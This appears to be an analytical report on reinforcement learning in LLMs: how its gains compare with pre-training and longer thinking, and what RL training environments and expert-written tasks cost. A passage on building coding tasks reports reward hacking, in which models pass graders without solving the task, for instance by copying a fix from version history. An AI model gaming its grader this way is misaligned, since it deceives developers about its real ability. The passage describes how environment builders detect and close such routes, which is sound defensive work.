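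With ordinary RL, a model learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems before continuing with RL, and repeated the process three times. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

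### Dividing the credit

If RL mainly makes existing ability more reliable, then pre-training supplied the ability, and continued progress depends on better pre-trained models. Gains from RL would shrink as success on a single attempt approached what the base model can do in many attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, that gap was still more than 40 points for all six RL algorithms they compared. If RL can add new ability, progress could continue past this limit, and more of the credit would belong to RL and its training tasks. The teacher in Cai and colleagues' experiment makes that credit harder to assign, as do borrowed reasoning traces.

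Greater reliability does raise benchmark scores, though, because most benchmarks measure success on a single attempt, or an average over single attempts. On the 2024 AIME, RL on maths raised Qwen's single-attempt score to 33.5%, about what its base model achieves with four attempts and a perfect checker to pick the right answer (32.3%). Most users have no such checker. Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error in only 12% of cases, but at 99% per step it succeeds in 82%. RL could therefore lengthen METR's time horizons considerably without teaching a model any step it could never do before.

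It is harder to divide the credit between pre-training and RL because each makes the other more productive. Suppose that a weak base model scores 30 after a certain amount of RL and would gain 4 points from ten times as much RL, while a better pre-trained model scores 40 with the same initial amount and would gain 6. Better pre-training alone adds 10 points and more RL alone adds 4, but both together add 16. The remaining 2 points appear only when both inputs grow, so assigning them to either one is a matter of convention. Estimating RL's contribution from the weak model's gains will also understate it for the strong model, and most of the published experiments used models much weaker than those that set the records.

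## Comparing released models: RL training, longer thinking and better technique

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's or Anthropic's training with more or less RL, but they can compare two released models when one appears to be the other with reasoning training added. These comparisons show a large gain from very little extra training compute. Analysts disagree about how much of the gain comes from the training itself and how much from the longer answers that reasoning models write, though part of the disagreement is about how to count the gain.

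### What o1 gained over GPT-4o

Analysts often express such a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement. Epoch AI calculated it for o1 in 2025, on the assumption that o1 was GPT-4o with reasoning training. It collected the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then found the point where the curve reaches o1's score and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's:

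compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches o1's score / GPT-4o's compute

To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by pre-training alone, OpenAI would have needed about 9 times the compute used to train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so matching o1 would have taken about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

It used far less than that. Epoch AI thinks the early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. If an operation spent on RL were worth the same as one spent on pre-training, even 20% more compute would explain only a factor of 1.2, or about 8% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and leave a factor of 7.5 unexplained.

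Epoch AI calls reasoning training a major algorithmic innovation. That may be right, but the method can't show it, because it counts any gain that did not come from pre-training compute as algorithmic. The factor of 9 includes the effects of the new training problems and the extra inference compute o1 used during the test.

### Doubts about the factor of nine

Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious", including its choice of which base model to pair with each reasoning model. OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 started from, and Epoch AI considers o3 the most speculative case because it may have come from the later GPT-4.1. SemiAnalysis's account, in which o1 and o3 share GPT-4o as their base, would support the pairing. If the true base model was better than the assumed one, some of the measured gain came from the better base model.

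A second weakness has the opposite effect, making the method understate the gain from reasoning training. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve relates their scores to compute alone. Suppose that compute grew tenfold between two GPT models and that better methods were worth another factor of three. The rise in score would then have taken the equivalent of a thirtyfold increase in compute, but the curve would match it to a tenfold increase. If reasoning training produced a rise of the same size, the method would put the gain at 10 instead of 30.

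The scores may also be contaminated, meaning that test questions or close copies of them got into the training data. There are also few models to fit, because Epoch AI couldn't draw a usable curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok and had no compute estimates for Gemini. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with R1 would be a poor test anyway, because V3 had already learned from an earlier version of R1.

The gain also differs a lot between tasks. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark for which it had pairs. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. They were far ahead on a mock version of the AIME, but barely ahead on a creative writing test and on GeoBench, in which models guess where a photo was taken. Benchmark designers prefer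 questions with checkable answers, as Epoch AI points out, so the share of ordinary work that saw no benefit is probably higher than 10%.

### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is more informative than o1 because users can turn off its extended thinking. Anthropic described the model without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI therefore assumed that 3.7 was the October 2024 version of 3.5 with some reasoning training added.

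Its estimates of the compute-equivalent gain ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmark and thinking budget. For example, with up to 64,000 output tokens, the gain on the mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

To separate the effects of training and thinking, Epoch AI compared 3.5 with 3.7, first with 3.7's thinking off and then at three thinking budgets. It divided the gains with thinking by the gain without it to isolate the effect of thinking, which was roughly equal to the effect of training. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

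However, the model can still reason in its visible answer when extended thinking is off. Epoch AI found that 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 with thinking off, and that extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20. The half credited to training therefore includes some extra inference compute.

### Why Ord's split differs from Epoch AI's

Ord reanalysed the same data in October 2025, taking answer length into account throughout. He plotted the score of each version of 3.7 Sonnet against the logarithm of its average output length and fitted a straight line to the points. The older model, 3.5 Sonnet, lies slightly below this line. Ord calls the vertical distance the RL boost, and it estimates how much the new training added at the old answer length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers. The table gives both parts in percentage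 points.

| Benchmark | Gain at the old answer length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Most of the disagreement with Epoch AI on MATH level 5, a set of school competition problems, comes from the longer answers that 3.7 writes when thinking is off. Ord's line rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in length, or about 19 points per tenfold increase, so answers two to three times as long are worth 6 to 9 points. Ord counts those points as inference, while Epoch AI's comparison counts them as training. If they are added to Ord's RL boost of 6 points, training accounts for 12 to 15 of the 34 points, or roughly 35% to 45%, which is not far from an even split.

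The units also affect the comparison, because Epoch AI splits up a factor of compute and Ord splits up percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, a few points near the bottom can correspond to a large factor of compute, so the same result can look bigger in one unit than the other. Ord acknowledges that a straight-line trend can't hold near 0% or 100%, but reports that the RL boost is also well below the inference part with S-shaped trends.

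The gains from RL training and longer thinking are hard to credit separately because each depends on the other, as with pre-training and RL. A model without reasoning training usually gains little from writing thirty times as much. Suppose 3.5 Sonnet had scored 40 on MATH at its normal length and 45 at thirty times that length, while 3.7 had scored 46 and 74 at the same two lengths. Training alone would add 6 points, length alone would add 5, and the two together would add 34. The other 23 points would appear only when both changed. Ord credits such points to inference, because the developer pays for the longer answers every time someone uses the model. Someone interested in what made the longer answers useful could credit them to RL with equal justification.

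The 45 in this example is invented, because 3.5 Sonnet had no setting for such long answers. To settle the matter, a developer would have to save copies of one pre-trained model at several stages of RL and test every copy at every answer length, which the companies could do easily. Ord notes that outsiders who instead compare successive public models will attribute improvements from every other source to RL. Commenters on Ord's essays similarly objected that such comparisons confuse changes in the base model, in post-training and in test settings.

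### Two slopes from the o1 launch

OpenAI published part of the necessary data in two charts when it launched o1. One shows accuracy on the AIME as RL compute grows, and the other shows it as inference compute grows. Ord used the charts to estimate how the two kinds of compute trade off.

Both charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis that covers a hundredfold increase. A later version from OpenAI includes relative values and confirms the range. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. It rises from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord describes the slope for RL compute as almost exactly half the slope for inference compute.

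Because the axes are logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases, so the factor has to be squared:

RL factor = (inference factor)^(inference slope / RL slope)

With a ratio of 2, matching 3 times more inference takes about 10 times more RL, and matching 100 times more inference takes 100², or 10,000, times more.

The exponent makes the result sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. Taking 33% and 66% as exact gives a ratio of 1.82 and an RL factor of about 4,300. The curve from the o3 launch, on another version of the AIME, rises from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,400. These figures are close enough to 10,000 to support the broad claim for OpenAI's early models, but they all come from that company's results on one kind of maths test.

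The RL chart may also measure more than the effect of RL. Answers tend to grow longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did. Unless OpenAI held the length fixed, part of the rise in the chart comes from extra inference compute, and the effect of RL at a constant length is even smaller.

Longer rollouts might also explain why the slope is shallow. Ord connects the poor scaling with how little a model learns from each operation in RL compared with pre-training, but a constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope. If the average rollout length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is then half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. If this explanation is right, a developer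 that kept rollouts short without hurting accuracy would get better returns.

### From inference to pre-training

Ord extends the argument to pre-training using two older estimates that inference compute must grow about 1,000 times to match a hundredfold increase in training compute. Compute grew roughly a hundredfold between GPT generations, so matching the effect of one generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute (1,000 squared).

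More recent data suggest a smaller number. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of inference. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens and those trained with around 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. If each tenfold increase in training compute is worth 14 times more inference, a hundredfold increase is worth about 200 times more. By Ord's rule, that equals roughly 43,000 times more RL, less than a twentieth of Ord's million. This chain of estimates is too loose to support a particular number.

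Even the pessimistic version has an implication that is easy to miss. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. By Ord's own conversion, they had bought an improvement worth 100 times more pre-training for no more than twice the money. RL can therefore have poor returns to each further tenfold increase and still have been a bargain so far, because it started from almost nothing. (It also follows, in Ord's view, that the bargain must end once RL dominates the budget.)

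### Reading RL compute from token savings

Ord checked the rule against later models. o3 used ten times o1's RL compute, so it should match o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's chart of performance against tokens shows roughly that. *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) similarly found that o3-mini, a smaller model of the same generation as o3, is more accurate than o1-mini without reasoning for longer. More training thus improved OpenAI's models at a fixed length of reasoning, though not by a huge amount.

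Ord used the same rule to infer GPT-5's RL compute from its token savings. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a programming test, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. This inference is much weaker than the one for o3, where Ord could compare the token savings with a disclosed increase in RL. For GPT-5, the savings are the only evidence, and other improvements could have produced them.

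Differences of this size often arise between models for other reasons. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token efficiency, found that among models with 7 billion weights and similar accuracy, some use more than 3.3 times as many tokens as others, which it attributes to training methods and data. It also found that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for comparable results in maths and coding. Ord's rule would imply from this that OpenAI had used at least 26 times as much RL compute as DeepSeek, but token counts can't establish whether it did.

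### The case for better returns

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that more inference is often a cheaper way to improve performance than more RL when a model can solve the task at all by thinking longer. It questions the factor of 10,000, which comes from a few points on charts whose other details OpenAI has not disclosed.

It also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o3, when RL was a small part of the training budget and OpenAI had little reason to optimise it. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, on comparable tests. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but doubling the slope would overturn Ord's result, because the ratio in the exponent would fall from 2 to 1 and RL would scale as well as inference.

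Epoch AI expects that much of the improvement came from better and more varied tasks. If so, the change in slope reflects spending as well as technique, since developers have to pay for those tasks. Epoch also says that companies have put much of their RL effort since o3 into new fields, so progress on maths tests alone would understate what the extra compute achieved.

On costs, Epoch AI answers that expensive thinking soon becomes cheap. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27%. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December. Its tokens cost more, so the saving was about threefold over eight months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes a factor of about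 3 to better algorithms. Epoch AI's rough figure for the overall trend is the same, although it warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Ruiloba Portilla's estimates for another index range from a factor of 27 to 32,000 a year depending on the weighting, so the rate is very uncertain.

Falling prices are a good answer to the worry that AI will remain expensive to use, but they are less relevant to why capability has risen since 2024, because the record scores behind that trend come from new models at their most expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks was increasing by 3 to 18 times a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Inference compute was therefore another fast-growing input that a count of training compute leaves out.

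Longer thinking can also improve the next model, if a company trains it on answers that the current model reached by thinking for a long time. The next model then scores better at a fixed thinking length, and anyone comparing released models would attribute the improvement to training, even though inference compute was used to generate the data.

### Longer answers or larger tasks?

According to Epoch AI, RL also lets models complete tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of thinking, such as many of METR's tasks. Ord would reply that these tasks need very long outputs, so the user still pays for inference. Epoch AI partly agrees, but says harder tasks often require more steps anyway.

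Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, draws this distinction by comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose an older model completes one-hour tasks for $5 each when a person would charge $100, and a newer model completes four-hour tasks for $20 each when a person would charge $400. The newer model uses four times as much inference per task, but both models cost 5% as much as a person, so Greenblatt wouldn't call this inference scaling. If the newer model needed $80 per task, or 20% of the human cost, at least part of the improvement would have come from spending more relative to the size of the task.

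Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, as the graphs in the essay use invented data.

Ord answered with curves of cost against time horizon drawn from METR's data. The curves of most OpenAI models cross, so each model is cheaper at some horizons and more expensive at others. If extra RL simply made models better, o3 should reach every horizon more cheaply than o1. Greenblatt objected that these curves show what happens when a long run is cut off early. An agent that expects a large budget may leave an essential step until late, so it would look useless at a low budget even if it could have finished cheaply by planning for one. Ord accepted the point. Until someone tests models that are given small budgets from the start, the crossing curves are weak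 evidence against Greenblatt's view.

The distinction matters most for the time horizon, which rises only when models complete longer tasks, so some growth in token use is unavoidable. On a fixed set of exam questions, the tasks stay the same size, so any increase in tokens per question from a newer model is extra effort.

### Small models at every length

An experiment on small open models comes close to the full grid of tests that would settle the dispute. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) gave further RL on maths problems to Qwen3.5-4B, which already writes long chains of thought. They cut off every rollout at a fixed length and gave it no reward if it had not reached an answer. They tested the model at a series of token limits before and after this training. The table shows accuracy on the AIME for a run with a training limit of about 8,000 tokens.

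| Token limit in the test | Before the extra RL | After the extra RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

RL appears to add 41 points at 8,000 tokens but subtract 22 at 64,000. Training with a shorter limit of 4,000 tokens gave a swing of similar size, from a gain of 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens to a loss of 30.2 at 64,000, averaged over three runs. Two other small models, from Google and Nvidia, showed the same reversal. For these models, whether RL helps or hurts depends on the token length at which its effect is measured.

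Some of the gain at short lengths came from finishing within the token limit. The original Qwen model ran out of tokens on 95% of AIME attempts at the 8,000-token limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues interrupted it at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the AIME and by 56.2 points on GPQA Diamond. On the GPQA science questions, it had often worked out the answer without stating it. The trained model still scored well above it on the AIME, so RL had also taught the model to reach answers in fewer steps.

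The loss at long lengths is probably a side effect of the tight limit. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the model averaged 27,000 before training and only about 6,000 afterwards. Training on easier problems, which rarely reached the limit, reduced the loss at 64,000 tokens to 6.8 points. Commercial developers want their models to benefit from long thinking and have good reason to avoid such limits, so the result doesn't suggest that RL made their models worse. But it undermines any general division between RL and inference that is based on a comparison at one length, including Epoch AI's even split.

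### Commercial models at matched budgets

The best evidence on commercial models with inference compute held fixed comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models, from 4 to 4.6, and three of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Every model had the same tools, prompts and total token budget, which was 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. Each model attempted each task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether its submissions were correct.

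Newer models usually did better at the large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement into three parts, using their five main benchmarks and older data from hacking exercises. Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six benchmarks and solved the tasks within their range more reliably on five. They also used fewer tokens per solved task on four, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields.

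This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress is mostly longer thinking, or with a simple version of Ord's rule, in which more RL has the same effect as multiplying the token budget by some factor. Under that version, the older models should have caught up when given more tokens. On FrontierMath, however, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. That comparison used only 12 problems, so it deserves less weight than the pattern across all the benchmarks.

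Longer thinking still contributed a good deal on some tests. Increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, and going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder programming test, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising token budgets also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A trend measured at a small fixed budget can therefore miss progress that appears only in long runs. For this reason, Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* for publishing curves of performance against compute instead of single scores.

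Ruiloba Portilla found a similar pattern in a broader collection of public results. At the same number of tokens, models from later half-years scored higher. The gain from each additional token did not change consistently over time, but on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Training also seems to affect how much a model gains from extra inference. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on an easier test of tool use the smaller one gained more.

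Holding the token budget fixed rules out longer thinking as an explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The newer models may also have had better pre-training, data or algorithms. Version numbers don't indicate which of these changed. SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-5.5, though numbered like a small update to GPT-5.4, was the first public release built on a new and larger pre-trained model, code-named Spud. OpenAI and Nvidia said GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 chips, but SemiAnalysis reports that this cluster ran only the RL stage. Both the base model and the RL training had changed, so comparing GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at equal token counts would measure the combined effect of the two changes.

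## Interviews and prices: what training environments and expert graders cost

Comparisons of released models can't distinguish the effect of RL compute from that of the training tasks, which are a separate expense. Around the start of 2026, an expert-made task typically cost between $200 and $2,000, which may be about as much as the computing needed to train on it. AI-written tasks can cost less than a dollar, but it is unclear how well they replace the expensive ones.

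### Making a coding task

Builders often make coding tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed. SemiAnalysis describes how the team behind SWE-rebench, a public set of Python tasks, automated this, and expects AI companies to do much the same. The SWE-rebench team started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 30,000 software projects. They kept only changes that solved a clearly described problem, were accepted into the project and came with tests. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing the project.

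Suppose a programmer fixed a calendar program that miscounted the days in leap years, and added a test. To turn this fix into a task, the builder restores the version from just before it, puts that version in a container (an isolated copy of the software it needs to run) and asks the model to correct the error. The grader then runs the tests. Before accepting the task, the builder checks that at least one test fails on the old version, that the programmer's fix makes every failing test pass, and that the fix breaks nothing else. Only 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original pull requests, passed all the filters.

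A task can pass these checks and still have a grader that the model can fool. Earning a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking. It was the most consistent concern in a study by Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. In the calendar example, the project's version history may still contain the later fix, so the model can copy it. The builder has to delete that part of the history, stop the model from looking up the solution online, then run the model again and check for other ways to cheat. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

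The builder also has to check that the model solves the task some of the time but not always. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If the model never succeeds, a second expert may try the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Hard tasks also need more compute, because it takes more rollouts to get a success. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 73% for a group of 64.

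### Making an office task

Office work rarely has ready-made tests, so experts write rubrics, or checklists of what a good answer must contain. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment from the data company Surge AI that simulates customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. The environment holds more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, products and warranty policies, and gives the model 23 tools for searching and changing them.

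In one task, the model has to check whether the parts in a customer's order fit together. It should find that the motherboard doesn't fit the case, recommend a different case and work out the new total. A second language model then checks the answer against each item in the rubric. The reward is the share of items satisfied, so an answer that meets six of eight gets 0.75.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 of these tasks with 16 rollouts each. It then satisfied the whole rubric on 36.8% of 150 new tasks, up from 25.4% before training. It also gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a test that uses quite different software. But Surge sells environments, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Mehta and colleagues also did not train a second model on cheaper tasks for comparison, so the result shows that such tasks can help but not whether they are worth their price.

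Some of these simulated companies take a lot of labour. *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026) republished, describes projects at the data company Mercor in which lawyers, consultants or bankers act as a team at an invented firm, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, including meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team uses them to devise tasks that the current model fails, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers.

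### Who builds environments and what limits supply

SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell RL environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also sell them, and can assign many experts to a project quickly. AI companies also build their own, which avoids suppliers' margins and keeps their training plans private. Software companies such as Salesforce or Slack know their own products best, and Barber and Denain think many such companies help build tasks as part of partnerships with AI companies.

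The interviewees thought the main limit was managing experts and checking their work as the number of tasks grew. They did not think experts were especially hard to find. A researcher at an AI company complained that many copies of websites are buggy and useless for training. Several of the interviewees sell environments and have an interest in stressing how hard quality is to achieve, but researchers who work for buyers made the same complaint. If they are right, a developer with more money can rent more chips much faster than it can obtain more good tasks.

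Pressure on the experts can also lower quality. In the Verge report, a retail specialist had to write tasks that a model would fail, and the time limit for each fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. She began asking chatbots to write them, which the data companies forbid, so some tasks sold as human expertise are partly written by AI.

### Prices and hourly pay

In January 2026, SemiAnalysis put the price of a copy of a website at about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Several interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one said $20,000 was possible but rare.

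A single copy of an office program may support hundreds of tasks. If 200 tasks share an environment, a $20,000 website adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of an office program adds $1,500. The price of a task therefore depends heavily on how many others use the same environment, and it is unclear whether the quoted range includes part of the environment's cost.

Two founders independently said that a developer pays four to five times as much to be the only buyer of a task. A task that costs $500 when several companies can buy it would cost $2,000 to $2,500 under an exclusive contract, although the model would learn the same from it. A developer that switches to exclusive contracts can spend far more without training on any more tasks.

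Experts' hourly pay accounts for much of the cost. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor gave its average rate in January as $86 an hour. In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) described a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour. At $86 an hour, the retail specialist's 3.5 hours would cost about $300 and the original 8 hours nearly $700, excluding review and the supplier's profit. Both amounts fall within the range interviewees gave for one task.

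The highest rates get the most attention. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting from October, lists hourly rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Advisor Perspectives ran a higher figure in a February headline, *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

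Most listings offer much less. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that recruitment platforms advertised on 4 December 2026. For legal work, the medians ranged from $20 to $141 an hour across 11 platforms, and for software work from $30 to $110 across 18. The medians differ partly because platforms hire in different countries. These are advertised rates, and workers told The Verge that pay often fell as a project went on.

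### Mechanize's calculation

Mechanize is a start-up that builds and sells RL environments for software engineering. Its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that developers should pay much more for each task, because training on a task is itself expensive. They assumed that a rollout would soon average 500,000 tokens, and priced the tokens at the $15 per million that xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

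500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480 per training run

They then assumed that a developer would use each task five times, in experiments and final runs, for a total of $2,400 in computing. They thought $100 was too little to spend on a task that would use that much computing, and predicted that within about a year developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task.

The length of 500,000 tokens was a projection. Erdil and colleagues estimated that advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, which would reduce the total for five uses to $480. They also took the group size of 64 rollouts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published settings specify 16. With 16 rollouts of 500,000 tokens, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five uses, although very hard tasks may well need the larger group.

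The $15 price is also questionable. Erdil and colleagues treat it as an opportunity cost because a company could sell the same computing to customers, but this holds only if customers would buy it. The company's own cost is lower, perhaps a third of that price, according to Greenblatt (2025) in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post and discussion from the AI safety group Redwood Research. At $5 per million tokens, the total for five uses would be $800.

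Greenblatt estimates that the computing for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize assumes 64 rollouts in each of five uses. That total of 320 is within Greenblatt's range, so the two disagree about the cost of a rollout, which Mechanize puts at $7.50. Greenblatt expects many training tasks to be short, but accepts that the gap is smaller for the hardest programming tasks.

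He thought Mechanize's forecast for the average environment was at least ten times too high. He expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they already know how to buy more chips but can't quickly spend more on environments effectively.

The interviewees' range of $200 to $2,000 is closer to Mechanize's forecast than to what Greenblatt's figures imply. But the range is for tasks that companies buy, and developers also generate many tasks automatically. DeepSeek, for example, extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2, which would have cost $4.9 million at $200 each. If V3.2's RL took 10% as much chip time as V3's pre-training, it cost only about $540,000 at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek almost certainly paid far less than $200 for its average task, which supports Greenblatt's doubts about averages even if leading American companies pay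 thousands for their best tasks.

### Why tasks and compute are complements

Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose that half of all $100 tasks are faulty and teach the model nothing, compared with a tenth of all $1,000 tasks. If training on each task takes $2,400 of computing, a working task costs $5,000 in total from the cheap supplier:

($100 + $2,400) / 0.5 = $5,000

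It costs about $3,800 from the expensive supplier, so the developer saves money even though it pays ten times as much per task. If computing costs only $100 per task, the cheap supplier is the better choice, at $400 against about $1,200. The two suppliers cost the same when computing costs a little over $1,000 per task. The dispute over computing costs therefore affects which tasks a developer should buy.

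The example assumes that the developer can't find the faulty tasks before training. A few dozen rollouts will reveal many that are impossible or too easy, and removing those early makes the cheap supplier more attractive. Graders that reward cheating are harder to spot, and they do more harm than tasks that teach nothing, because they train the model to cheat.

Complementarity also makes it hard to attribute gains to RL compute alone. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model twice with equal compute, changing only how they divided the data among environments, tasks and rollouts per task. The success rates differed by 14 percentage points. Part of that difference could reflect spending on a wider range of environments rather than better technique.

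He and colleagues also measured separately the effect of increasing each kind of data. In maths and coding, doubling the number of environments removed about 25% of the reducible error (measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate). Doubling the number of tasks removed 16%, and doubling the rollouts per task removed 7%. When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. The researchers consider the order of the three effects more reliable than the exact values. Their largest model had only 14 billion weights.

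### A stock that developers can reuse

A developer pays for an environment once and can use it to train several models. SemiAnalysis reports that companies also save the rollouts from earlier runs and reuse them in later training. The input to this year's model is therefore all the environments and rollouts the developer still uses, including those it paid for in earlier years.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on environments and tasks, and a quarter of the existing stock becomes obsolete each year. The usable stock is worth $100 million in the first year, $175 million in the second and $231 million in the third, so the input more than doubles while annual spending stays flat.

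Tasks become obsolete mostly because models get better at them. The environment can last longer, since a developer can add harder tasks to the same copy of a website. Training a model repeatedly on the same tasks also eventually causes overfitting, as the controlled experiments with repeated problems showed, but the overfitting does not carry over to a new model.

Whether expensive tasks make sense depends heavily on reuse, because a buyer that uses them for several models can spread the cost. At $200 each, the lowest price in the interviewees' range, Mehta and colleagues' 1,000 tasks would have cost $200,000. Their 16,000 rollouts would have cost $120,000 at Mechanize's $7.50 per rollout and at most $16,000 by Greenblatt's estimate. At either price, the tasks would have cost more than the computing for a single run.

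### AI-written tasks as a cheaper substitute

Researchers have also used language models to build environments, write tasks and program graders. *EnvScaler* (2026) generates simulated software tools, and *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) generates copies of apps. *SCALECUA* (2026) produces computer tasks, each with its own grading program. *EnactToM* (2026) generates tasks for a benchmark rather than for training, but it also reports the cost of rejected attempts.

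| Source | What the AI system made | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *EnvScaler* | an environment; a scenario within it | about $1; about $0.06 |
| *GUI-GENESIS* | an app environment | $0.27 |
| *SCALECUA* | an accepted task with its grader | $0.93 to $1.01 |
| *EnactToM* | a task, before and after counting rejects | $0.74; $9.70 |
| He and colleagues | an environment; a task | $3.80 to $4.10; $0.15 to $0.21 |

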